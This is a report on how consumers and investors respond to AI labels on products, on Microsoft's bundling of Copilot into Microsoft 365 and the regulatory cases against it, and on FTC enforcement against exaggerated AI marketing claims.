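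Participants then rated the insurer from 1 to 7 and rated how likely they were to renew.

| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the insurer | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Falsely claiming to use AI made almost no difference compared with truthfully claiming it. The gaps were 0.04 standard deviations for attitude and 0.13 for renewal (Cohen's *d*), and neither was statistically significant. Hiding AI made a large difference compared with truthfully denying it, with gaps of 0.97 and 0.78. Participants felt more betrayed by the hidden AI, which the researchers think explains the result. They suggest that people expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI but suspect a bad motive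 when one conceals it.

This does not mean that people forgive AI-washing. The researchers compared an insurer that falsely boasted about its AI with an honest one whose AI had just left the customer short of money, and participants disliked both. Average ratings were around 2.4 on a scale that starts at 1, so the dishonest insurer couldn't have scored much lower. Health insurance is also an unusual case, since Americans have read about insurers using algorithms to deny claims. Someone who buys an "AI" refrigerator and discovers it has no AI is missing a feature they may have paid for, and could be angrier.

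The most relevant comparison for a product maker, which the researchers did not highlight, is between the insurer that truthfully said it had no AI and the one that truthfully said it had some. The insurer without AI scored 0.90 points higher on attitude and 1.02 points higher on renewal. Both gaps are about two thirds of a standard deviation, calculated from the published averages and spreads. They reflect both the AI itself and the claim about it, but they agree with the Washington State result that mentioning AI does not help a seller.

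### Expecting more and getting the same

The computer mouse experiment by von Felten and colleagues points the other way, at least until people start using the product. The researchers gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and asked them to click on targets of different sizes and distances. Each student did this three times with the same mouse, which was described once as ordinary, once as using AI to predict and smooth its movements, and once as using AI to adjust to signals from the student's body. To make the AI descriptions convincing, the researchers staged a small setup error and had students rest a hand on a fake sensor.

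| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Body-sensing AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is easier) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Students expected to do better with AI, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but did about the same. The drop in usability for the body-sensing version looks large, but it was not statistically significant in the test suited to the data. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The students were young and mostly from technical subjects. The question asked them to compare the three versions, which may have encouraged them to guess that the advanced one would do best.

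In interviews, students described the predictive version as "smoother" and "faster", although it was the same mouse, and nobody suspected a trick. Owners of real products who report that an AI feature helps may likewise be describing what they expected from it. A survey of satisfied owners is therefore weaker evidence of user benefit than a comparison in which nobody knows which version they have.

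The mouse and television results can both be true because the researchers asked different questions, and nobody asked the students whether they would pay for the mouse. Someone may expect a product with AI to be more capable and still be less comfortable buying it.

Other recent experiments find that AI sometimes makes people more willing to buy. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared reactions to a firm that used AI to make sure it followed moral rules with reactions to a firm that used a person. Among 396 participants, those who read about the AI were more willing to buy. In the product category with lower moral risk, average willingness to buy was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the person, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. In the higher-risk category, the averages were 4.86 and 4.48. Because the risk was moral, the result doesn't contradict the Washington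 State finding about anxious purchases. The AI was also checking the firm's conduct, so participants may have preferred it because they trusted a firm's employees even less than its software.

*The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention* (Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues, 2026) assumes that consumers resist AI and proposes reducing that resistance by telling buyers in plain words about the human data behind a system. A company might say, for example, that it developed its ready meals with AI trained on millions of people's tastes. The first experiment supported the idea. Studies of products that AI helped design but that don't contain AI have had mixed results. *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)* lists several in which people preferred such products and several in which they did not.

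### What PC makers learned

The best sales evidence comes from personal computers, because makers spent more than a year promoting "AI PCs". These computers have an NPU, a part of the processor designed to run AI software on the machine itself. The evidence is more about the label and the hardware than about any particular feature, because an NPU is not a language model and can be useful for other things.

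At CES in January 2026, Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, told journalists that consumers were "not buying based on AI". Thurrott's *Dell Exec Says Consumers Aren’t Buying New PCs “Based on AI”* also quotes him as saying that AI "probably confuses them more than it helps them understand a specific outcome." A year earlier, Dell had been "all about the AI PC", but according to Tom's Guide's *Dell's head of product*, the company was now pulling back from promoting its computers that way. Terwilliger's remark is unusually good evidence for a trade fair statement because Dell had good reason to say the opposite, though it is still one executive's summary, without figures.

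However, Dell kept the AI hardware. Terwilliger confirmed, and heise online's *Dell* (2026) also reported, that every product the company was announcing had an NPU. Anyone who bought one of those computers therefore got an AI PC, whether or not they wanted one.

Sales figures are hard to interpret because a rising share of AI PCs can coexist with flat demand for them. *AI PC momentum accelerates* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AI PCs made up nearly 60% of HP's shipments in the fourth quarter, against a target of 50%. But *HP, Lenovo, and Dell took the biggest hit* (Hunt, 2026) reports that worldwide PC shipments fell 20% in the third quarter of 2026, and HP's fell 31%. If a maker sold 100 computers one year, 40 of them AI PCs (an invented figure), and 69 the next year, 41 of them AI PCs, the share of AI PCs would rise from 40% to 59% even though the maker sold only one more AI PC.

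It is also hard to tell from prices whether buyers want AI. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reports that makers were earning more by selling fewer, more expensive AI PCs. Some buyers may have been paying extra for AI, but AI data centers had also driven up the price of memory chips, which would make computers more expensive whether or not buyers wanted an NPU.

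Usage would be better evidence than sales, because an owner can ignore a feature that came with the machine. Appliance and PC makers have usage data for any feature that runs over the internet, since their own or their providers' computers handle each request, but they rarely publish it. The number of Family Hub owners who still speak to Bixby after six months would be better evidence of user benefit than any of the experiments above, and Samsung could probably produce it quickly.

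### Why use a label that puts buyers off?

Makers may print "AI" on the box to appeal to investors, who have rewarded talk about AI, even if the word makes people less willing to buy the product. Start-ups may have a similar incentive. HEC Paris reports that companies labelled as AI start-ups can attract 15% to 50% more funding than other technology firms, although MMC Ventures attributed the larger sums partly to the technology itself.

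In the earlier refrigerator example, a 0.1% rise in the company's share price left shareholders $1 million ahead after the cost of the model. If each refrigerator earns a profit of $500, losing 2,000 of the company's 100,000 sales would cancel that gain. A 0.2% rise, the size of the initial reaction that Li found to AI talk, would leave shareholders $11 million ahead, enough to offset 22,000 lost sales. So investors' enthusiasm could make up for a 2% or a 22% fall in sales, depending on a difference in the share price that most people wouldn't notice.

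A company can tell investors about its AI without telling shoppers. Dell did roughly this in 2026, when it kept the NPUs and toned down the marketing. Investor pressure can explain why a maker adds a model and talks about it on earnings calls. It is a less convincing explanation for putting "AI" in a washing machine's name, since product names are mainly for shoppers.

People may also shop differently from how they answer surveys. In an experiment, the label may be the only difference between two descriptions, so people notice it. In a shop, they also consider price, brand, and size. Even if the label lowers average purchase intention, it can raise profit if some buyers spend more. Suppose 20 of every 100 shoppers buy a plain refrigerator that earns $500, for a total profit of $10,000. With AI on the box, only 18 buy, but six of them choose a premium version that earns $300 more. The total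 profit is then $10,800, so the maker has reason to keep the label even though the average shopper likes the product less.

Only an experiment with real purchases could show how often an AI label reduces sales. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes one on a car-sales website in Asia, which randomly assigned 152,634 users to different versions of the site over nine months. The site labelled some summaries of customer reviews as written by AI, so the experiment can't show how a label on the car itself would affect sales. An appliance shop could use the same method. If 2% of visitors normally buy, about 75,000 visitors to each version of a page would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.8%. Large online retailers have that many visitors, and some have probably run the test without publishing the results.

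The effect may also depend on the product. In the Washington State experiments, the label did harm in all eight categories, but it did more harm for risky purchases. A maker of cheap headphones may therefore lose very little by adding the label, while an appliance maker that does the same may lose more.

What the maker says about the AI could matter more than the type of product. In the experiments where AI raised expectations or intentions, the researchers usually told people what it was for, such as steadying a cursor or checking a firm's conduct. In the television descriptions, the bare term put people off. In Pangram's *Shop ‘til You Slop* (2025), Gursoy advises companies to explain how the AI benefits the buyer. Terwilliger, who had tried to use AI as a selling point for computers, makes almost the same point in complaining that it doesn't help people understand "a specific outcome".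 No experiment here directly compares a bare label with a stated benefit on the same appliance, so this remains a guess. If it is right, gratuitous AI features are especially hard to market, because their makers can say little about them except that they use AI.

Makers may also be wrong about what buyers want. Gursoy thinks companies assume an AI label helps and haven't checked. Dell in effect tested this by selling AI PCs for a year. Appliance makers will probably take longer to find out, because people replace refrigerators much less often than laptops, and few tell a manufacturer why they bought a different one.

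## How unwanted features are sold through bundles and defaults

A company can also get an AI feature to people without persuading them to choose it. It can bundle the feature with a product they already want, either by selling the two only together or by making the bundle the default. Dell did a mild version of this when it put an NPU in every computer it announced. Microsoft went further with Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. In October 2024 it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian home plans and raised their prices.

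### How a bundle hides a lack of demand

A company adds the feature to a product that people would find hard to give up, then raises the price of the whole product, so nobody sees a separate price for the feature. If it keeps a version without the feature, it stops advertising that version. Most subscriptions then renew automatically, and each renewal counts as another paying customer for the feature, even if that customer never opens it.

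In Australia, the annual price of the Personal plan, for one person, rose 46%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan, for up to six people, rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179. Suppose that ten of every 100 annual Personal subscribers think Copilot is worth the extra A$50 and the other 90 do not. The prices in the table are real, but the subscribers' behavior is hypothetical.

| What the company does | What 100 subscribers do | People with Copilot | Revenue a year |
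|---|---|---|---|
| Sells Copilot separately for A$50 | 10 buy it | 10 | A$11,400 |
| Adds Copilot and tells everyone about a cheaper plan without it | 60 switch, 40 stay | 40 | A$12,900 |
| Adds Copilot and shows the cheaper plan only to people who are cancelling | 5 leave, 5 switch, 90 stay | 90 | A$14,855 |

Ten people want Copilot at that price in every row, yet the company can truthfully report 10, 40 or 90 subscribers who have it.

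Before the change, the same 100 people paid A$10,900. At the new price, 69 of them would together pay slightly more than that, so the company could lose 31 subscribers and still take in more money, leaving aside the cost of running Copilot. On the Family plan it could lose 22. Losses that large are unlikely when people use the product to open their documents. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, chair of Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, called the Office apps "essential in many people's lives" and noted that they have few substitutes.

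Investors see even less of this than the company does. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list 17% growth in home subscription revenue for July to September 2026, but the highlights don't include a count of Copilot users. Part of that growth probably still comes from the price rise. Microsoft extended the change worldwide in January 2025 but charged the new price only at renewal, so an annual subscriber who renewed in December 2024 paid the old price until December 2025.

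### What Microsoft told its Australian subscribers

Microsoft announced the Australian change in a blog post on October 31, 2024, and said the increase reflected value it had added over the past decade. It then emailed people whose subscriptions renewed automatically. About 2.7 million people received a first email at least 30 days before their renewal date, according to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which sets out the regulator's case. Microsoft wrote that it would charge them the new price unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing. Those who continued would keep their storage and security and also get "AI-powered features".

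A second email followed seven days before renewal, again stating that the subscriber would pay the new price unless they cancelled. (iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that customers had only seven days' warning, but that leaves out the first email.)

Subscribers could also keep their existing features, without Copilot, at the old price on a plan called Classic. Microsoft left this plan out of all three messages and its sales pages. To find it, a subscriber had to open the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

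The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a Personal plan for A$109 in April 2024. The customer received the first email on January 9, 2025, and the second on April 13, then paid A$159 on April 19 without learning that the Classic plan existed. The ACCC found out about Classic largely from people who had come across it while trying to cancel and had complained or posted on forums such as Reddit.

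### The suit and the refunds

The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled subscribers into believing that they had to either accept Copilot and pay more or cancel their subscriptions.

The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic to increase the uptake of Copilot, which the company "knew many consumers were sceptical of". If proved, this would be the best evidence so far that a company used a bundle to cover up weak demand. The only documents attached to the statement are the blog post and the two emails, which cannot show what Microsoft's managers knew.

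The regulator is seeking penalties against Microsoft and compensation for subscribers. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the company's benefit from it, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's adjusted turnover. If all 2.7 million people had renewed on annual plans at the new prices, Microsoft would have collected an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in a year. Only part of that could count as a benefit of the alleged conduct, since some subscribers would have kept Copilot anyway.

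In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) apologised and conceded that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It offered anyone who switched to Classic by December 31, 2025 a refund of the price difference, backdated to their first renewal after November 30, 2024. The person in the ACCC's example would have got A$50 back.

The offer started badly. CX Today's *Microsoft’s refund glitch deepens customer trust challenge amid Australian legal action* reports that some emails contained the wrong link, which Microsoft admitted, and that some Family subscribers could switch only to the Personal version of Classic. Other people doubted that the email was real. In *Is the email I received genuine from Microsoft, and have I been over charged?*, posted on Microsoft's forum, the Family subscriber Pallari (2025) asked whether the link was safe and why the price had jumped from A$139 to A$179.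 Microsoft had explained the increase in emails a year earlier, but this subscriber seems to have missed or forgotten them, as people easily do when a payment is automatic.

iTnews reported that the refunds could cost Microsoft up to A$175 million. That is about what 2.7 million people would have overpaid at A$5 a month for 13 months, so the estimate seems to be based on almost everyone switching. The number of people who actually took the refund would be very informative, because they had seen both plans described side by side, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have published it.

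*Hidden Choices* (2025), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, notes that the ACCC welcomed the refund offer but continued to seek penalties. Microsoft then closed the cheaper Classic plan to subscribers in Australia and New Zealand who had not switched by December 31, 2025, according to a company notice quoted in Office Watch's *Last Chance* (2025). Someone who ignored the refund email therefore now faces roughly the choice Microsoft originally described, which is to pay for Copilot or leave, perhaps for a more limited plan or a one-time purchase of Office.

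### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft has since filed its defence. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), the company accepts that it sent the messages and left Classic out, but denies that this misled anyone.

It argues first that continuous improvement is "the essence of a subscription software model", so Copilot was one more update to a product that subscribers expected to change. It adds that, apart from currency adjustments, the price rise was the first in Australia since Microsoft introduced the plans there in about 2013 and 2014. The argument has some merit, since people who wanted a version of Office that stayed the same could buy one outright. But as Maddocks replies, it explains why Microsoft added Copilot, not why the company told subscribers about only two of their three options.

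Microsoft's better argument is that Classic was a "retention offer". Many companies offer a discount to customers who are about to leave, which would make no sense if they had to announce it to everyone. Microsoft adds that Classic was a downgrade because it would receive no further AI-related updates and would eventually disappear.

A retention offer usually gives a departing customer something better than they had, but Classic gave subscribers the features they already had at the price they were already paying, and many people who had no wish to leave would have wanted that. Treating Classic as a retention offer also fits poorly with the apology, in which Microsoft regretted not having explained the plan more clearly to subscribers in general, "not just to those who opted to cancel". Maddocks thinks the plan's limited life may affect the remedy but probably won't defeat the claim.

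Microsoft also argues that subscribers had enough information to find Classic. Both emails mentioned managing the subscription, and in January 2025 the company published a blog post and a support article explaining that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time. That information was public three months before the renewal in the ACCC's example, but it came too late for anyone who renewed in December 2024, and most people do not read support articles about software they already use. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader, and a line about managing a subscription does not suggest that the old plan is still available.

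A further argument, that the Australian subsidiary was only a reseller, concerns which company is liable.

The law firm Maddocks expects Microsoft to have a hard time defending the case brought by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC. The firm's earlier article was more cautious, because Australian consumer law did not then prohibit "dark patterns", designs that steer people toward choices they would not otherwise make. The ACCC had argued that the law needed new rules for such practices. It therefore has to prove that Microsoft's messages were misleading, not just that the design was unfair. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

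### The British and Italian investigations

The Italian Competition Authority also opened an investigation, on June 26, 2026. It suspects that Microsoft gave information about the price rise in fragments and did not make it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, an image tool (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). It also objects to the default, which moved people to the more expensive plan unless they withdrew, and is considering whether this was an "aggressive" practice that unduly restricted their freedom of choice. Microsoft promised to cooperate (Calatayud, 2026, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*). The authority does not seem to have reached a decision by December.

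Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on July 27, 2026 into whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises. British subscribers received Copilot at no extra charge from January 2025 until their next renewal, then moved automatically to the higher price unless they acted. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* gives the annual price of the Personal plan with Copilot as £84.99, 42% more than the £59.99 Classic plan without it.

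The free period strengthens the default because people already have the feature when payment starts, and refusing to pay means losing it. It also gives them a fair chance to try the feature. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), schedules evidence gathering until December 2026 and an update by the end of the year. The CMA stresses that it has made no finding. Its investigation relies on existing law about unfair commercial practices. Separate British rules against "subscription traps" should take effect in spring 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

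New Zealand's regulator has also written to Microsoft. The consumer group Consumer NZ reported afterwards that its members were seeing no change in how the company described its plans. (The Australian case *Peters v Microsoft*, which the Federal Court dismissed in November 2026, is unrelated. According to Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*, it arose from one man's emails with the company about a browser-security idea.)

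None of these regulators is asking whether Copilot is useful. In remarks reported by Rasdien in *ACCC sues Microsoft Australia over allegations it misled 2.7 million Microsoft 365 subscribers*, Cass-Gottlieb accepted that businesses are free to change their services and set their own prices. The messages could be misleading even if Copilot were worth far more than A$50 a year to most subscribers.

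These cases are limited in what they can do about gratuitous integration. The ACCC's present case exists only because Microsoft created the cheaper Classic plan and left it out of its emails. A company can avoid a similar suit by telling customers about its cheaper plan or by not offering one.

### Features that arrive in an update

Some companies add AI to products without raising the price. In December 2025, owners of LG televisions found that a software update had put a Copilot icon on the home screen and that they couldn't delete it. LG said the icon was only a shortcut to Copilot in the television's web browser and promised to let owners remove it. When WhatsApp users complained in 2025 that they couldn't remove the button for Meta's AI assistant, Meta kept the button and described the feature as optional because users didn't have to press it.

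Meta has a point, because an icon that someone ignores does them little harm. By the with-and-without test, it adds a bit of clutter and perhaps some worry about privacy. But it affects everyone who has the product, and the company gains an audience it can describe to investors or sell to a model provider, as Samsung does when Google pays it to install Gemini.

Bundling can change how much demand a feature appears to have, as it did with Gemini in Google's office software. Until January 2025, business customers could add Gemini for $20 per user per month. Google then included it in the plans and raised the price of a standard one from $12 to $14. Charging every user $2 more brings in as much as selling a $20 add-on to one user in ten. Customers who had been buying the add-on with a standard plan saved $18 per user per month, while those who had never wanted Gemini paid $2 more. Google also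 lost the sales data that showed what share of customers would pay for Gemini by itself.

### Separate sale, opt-in and off switches

Selling the feature separately is the most direct remedy. Only people who choose it pay for it, and the company learns how much people value it.

Software companies reasonably object that bundles such as Microsoft Office can be good for buyers. Suppose Ann would pay A$100 for a word processor and A$20 for a spreadsheet, and Ben would pay the reverse. If the company sells the programs separately, its best price is A$100 each, and Ann and Ben buy one program each. If it sells both together for A$120, they each get both programs, and the company earns A$240 instead of A$200.

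The argument for bundling is weaker for a language model, because a model costs money each time someone uses it, while an extra copy of a spreadsheet program costs almost nothing to supply. Ann and Ben also chose to buy the bundle at its full price, whereas Microsoft's subscribers already had the programs they wanted and then had to pay more to keep them. A company can keep most of the advantage of bundling by offering the older plan alongside the bundle, as Microsoft eventually did in its refund email. Maintaining two versions adds costs, but Microsoft did it for Classic.

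A second possibility is to include the feature but leave it off until the user turns it on. Makers can object that many people never look through settings and would miss a useful feature. Defaults do have a large effect. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. The question was hypothetical and organ donation is very different from office software, but the result without a default suggests that a company could do better than either default by asking each user once, with no answer already selected and the price of each option on the screen. Unlike the organ donation result, the share of users who chose Copilot this way might be close to the opt-in rate, and Microsoft could find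 out within a month.

An off switch is the weakest remedy and the easiest for a maker to accept. Mozilla added one to its Firefox browser in February 2026. A single setting blocks current AI features and any that Mozilla adds later, and it stays in place when Firefox updates, so someone who dislikes AI only has to choose once. Microsoft has also added settings that disable Copilot in key apps such as Word, noting that AI help is sometimes unwanted or, in some academic work, forbidden.

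Neither company appears to have published how many people use these switches. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it would leave out people who dislike the feature but have not looked for the setting.

Turning a feature off also doesn't lower the price. This doesn't matter in Firefox, which is free, but an Australian who turns Copilot off in Word still pays A$159 a year. Getting the money back requires switching to a cheaper plan, Classic, and Microsoft controls how long that plan lasts. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic Explained* says that by April 2026 Microsoft described Classic as a limited option that only some existing subscribers would see, usually while cancelling. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic* also cites reports that Microsoft has moved some Classic subscribers to the more expensive plan at renewal without notice. For an American with a Personal plan, that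 raises the price from $70 to about $100 a year.

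## How the law treats false and inflated AI claims

The regulators pursuing Microsoft object to how it described its prices and plans. Other cases are about AI-washing. The US agency most involved is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Congress's 1938 ban on deceptive business practices.

### From the advertisement to the evidence

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It covers claims about any product, although it does not mention AI. Under a policy statement still in use (FTC, 1983), the agency's staff identify deception by working out what claim a reasonable buyer would take from an advertisement, then deciding whether that claim is likely to affect the purchase. If the claim is about something measurable, they also check whether the seller had evidence for it before making it.

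Suppose a company advertises a refrigerator with the line "Our AI keeps vegetables fresh twice as long." A reasonable buyer would think the AI makes vegetables last twice as long as they would in a similar refrigerator. If they did last that long, but because of a better door seal, the claim would still be misleading. The FTC judges an ad by the overall impression it gives, so small print often can't correct a false headline. An ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable buyers. But sellers are not responsible for every foolish reading. In a 1963 decision, the FTC gave the example of Danish pastry, which American bakers may sell under that name even though a few people might think it all comes from Denmark.

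The FTC also generally ignores puffery, exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. "The smartest kitchen ever" would probably qualify. But the FTC did not excuse a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company made other grossly exaggerated claims alongside it.

The label "AI" is harder to classify. Fernandes and colleagues think a seller can defend calling a product "intelligent" when it uses basic automation. Calling a product "AI-enhanced" when it follows simple rules is riskier, according to Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026). The label could be defensible or risky on a washing machine that weighs the clothes and looks up the right amount of water. Section 5 doesn't define AI, so a case about such a machine would depend on what buyers think the label means.

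Whether a claim matters to the purchase is usually easy to settle, because the FTC presumes that anything an advertisement states outright matters to buyers. Companies don't normally pay to advertise things nobody cares about. A seller can try to rebut this presumption. In the Washington State experiments, the term "AI" made people less willing to buy, so a company caught lying about its AI could argue that nobody bought the product because of the claim. I doubt this would work, because the claim may attract some buyers even if average interest falls, and the FTC accepts a higher price for the version with the feature as evidence that the feature matters.

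Under the substantiation policy that the FTC adopted in the 1980s, a seller needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before the advertisement runs. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the law, although the FTC often won't sue once later evidence proves the claim true. The amount of evidence needed depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions tests, the seller must have those tests.

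The obvious evidence for the claim about the vegetables would be a comparison of two identical refrigerators, one with the AI switched off. This applies the with-and-without test only to the benefit the company advertised.

### The FTC's cases since September 2024

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, its chair at the time, said the cases made clear that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books." Inside Privacy reported that her successor, Andrew Ferguson, also wants to enforce existing law and to treat illegal conduct involving AI "no differently" from other illegal conduct.

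The table lists the main cases by the date the FTC announced them, except for Growth Cave, which is listed by its settlement date. The third column gives the FTC's allegations, which most of the companies settled without a trial.

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine, online shops (June 2024) | AI tools and guaranteed income | Buyers lost over $15.9 million | Ban on false AI claims |
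| DoNotPay, legal chatbot (Sept. 2024) | "The world's first robot lawyer" | No test against a lawyer's work | $193,000 and a warning to past subscribers |
| Ascend, online shops (Sept. 2024) | AI would help earn thousands a month | Buyers lost at least $25 million | Ban on false AI claims |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders, online shops and training (Sept. 2024) | $10,000 a month from an "AI-powered" business | No evidence for the earnings | Ban on false AI claims |
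| Rytr, writing assistant (Sept. 2024) | Offered to write reviews | Users could mass-produce fake reviews | Ban on review tools, reversed in Dec. 2025 |
| Evolv, security scanners (Nov. 2024) | AI finds weapons and ignores harmless items | Claims were false or unsupported | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition (Dec. 2024) | Very accurate, with no racial or gender bias | Lacked evidence | Ban on unsupported claims |
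| accessiBe, website software (Jan. 2025) | AI makes sites meet accessibility guidelines | It could not do so reliably | $1 million |
| Click Profit, online shops (March 2025) | AI-powered passive income | False claims about advanced AI | Judgments of over $20 million |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (April 2025) | 98% accurate | About 53% accurate in a test | Must hold evidence; no payment |
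| Air AI, sales software and coaching (Aug. 2025) | AI replaces human sales staff | Overstated abilities and earnings | $18 million judgment, $50,000 of it payable |
| Growth Cave, online courses (Jan. 2026) | AI automates "nearly 100%" of the work | Users did much of it by hand | Ban on false AI claims |
| Cox Media Group and two suppliers, advertising (May 2026) | AI finds buyers by listening through devices | No listening took place | $930,000 |

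DoNotPay's main problem was a lack of evidence. According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

Workado's claim was easier to check because it contained a number. AlgeriaTech puts the tested accuracy at about 53%, which is little better than a coin toss when half the texts are written by AI. *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, 2026) reports that Workado was not fined but must now have evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work.

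The order against Evolv covers claims about false alarms, screening speed and labor costs, as well as claims about finding weapons. Everything-PR concludes that a comparison with an existing product, such as a metal detector, needs its own evidence. The same rule could apply to appliance makers that advertise an AI refrigerator as better at preserving food than an ordinary one.

Growth Cave's AI software, GrowthBox, supposedly set up and ran an online course, but users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages for customers, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). The settlement bars the company from falsely claiming that a product uses AI to improve profits, effectiveness or efficiency. DLA Piper reads this as covering both products with no AI and products whose AI does less than promised. The FTC used nearly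 identical wording in its 2025 orders against the sellers of online shops.

From 2023, the broadcaster Cox Media sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through smart devices and identify people about to buy something. One sales pitch read "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." According to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media Group over AI-based advertising product* (2026), the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. It alleged that the company was reselling email lists bought from data brokers, at a large markup, and that many of the people on them lived nowhere near the advertiser.

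Cox Media told skeptical customers that people had agreed to the listening when they accepted the terms of an app or device. The FTC said this would not have been adequate consent, so a service that worked as advertised would also have broken the law. Cox Media did not admit wrongdoing, and said it had relied on a supplier's marketing materials and withdrawn them quickly. The FTC (2026) finalized the settlement in August.

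### Twelve cases or thirteen

Published totals of FTC AI-washing cases differ mainly because lawyers counted at different times. DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025) lists Air AI as the twelfth case since the start of 2024 and the fourth of 2025. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) lists Cox Media as the thirteenth, and Troutman also counts 13. There appears to have been no fourteenth case by early December 2026. The FTC demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes an inquiry into safety, not advertising.

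A Global Law Experts press release, *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases in 2025* (2026), and Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) both give a much higher count of at least a dozen cases in 2025 alone. This looks like a running total mistaken for a single year's. Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case* counts the Air AI case as only the third under the Trump administration, probably leaving out the accessiBe case because the FTC announced it a few weeks before the administration took office.

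The table also has 13 rows, but they may not be the same 13 cases. One could reasonably add NGL Labs, a messaging app that allegedly made false claims about AI moderation in 2024, and remove Rytr, because the FTC did not accuse it of exaggerating what its AI could do.

### Why no refrigerators appear on the list

Lawyers have observed that most of these cases involve money-making schemes and business software, and the table is consistent with this. Five of the 13 companies sold money-making schemes through online shops or courses. Six sold products mainly to organizations, if Rytr's writing assistant counts as such a product. Air AI did both, and DoNotPay sold legal help largely to individuals.

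None of the 13 cases is about an ordinary household product. The closest is the IntelliVision case, which involved facial recognition software used in home security systems. DLA Piper found that seven of the last eight cases involved claims made to other businesses.

Claims about household goods may still be false. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 refrigerators and charges $300 extra on each for AI that the refrigerator doesn't have. Together the buyers lose $30 million, more than the FTC's minimum estimate of what Ascend's customers lost. But each refrigerator owner loses only $300 and may never find out, whereas Ascend's customers each paid tens of thousands of dollars and noticed when the income didn't arrive.

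The FTC also has better legal tools against money-making schemes. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover buyers' money under Section 5 alone. DLA Piper explains that if Cox Media hadn't settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court. Specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities let the FTC seek refunds in court more directly, and it accused Air AI of breaking both.

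Even then, buyers may recover very little. Air AI's customers lost about $19 million, according to AlgeriaTech. AI Law Wiki's *FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* reports that the settlement suspends most of the $18 million judgment because the defendants can't pay, leaving $50,000 for customers. That is about a quarter of a cent for every dollar lost. The settlement also permanently bans the defendants from selling business opportunities, which probably matters more than the payment.

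Makers of household products may also tell fewer outright lies about AI. A refrigerator maker can rent a working language model for a few dollars a year, which is cheaper than defending a lawsuit. The threat of legal action may therefore push some makers away from AI-washing and toward adding language models their products don't need.

### Investors

A company can also break the law by misleading investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in 2024. The SEC found no support for Delphia's claim that it used clients' data to train AI that made investment decisions. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a total of $400,000.

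Presto Automation's case is closer to that of a product maker that rents its model. Presto sold restaurants a voice system that took customers' orders. State of AI reports that the SEC objected in January 2025 because Presto had not disclosed that another company developed and owned the AI, or how often people had to step in. Presto paid no penalty. The offense was misleading investors about its business. Renting the AI and using human help were both legal.

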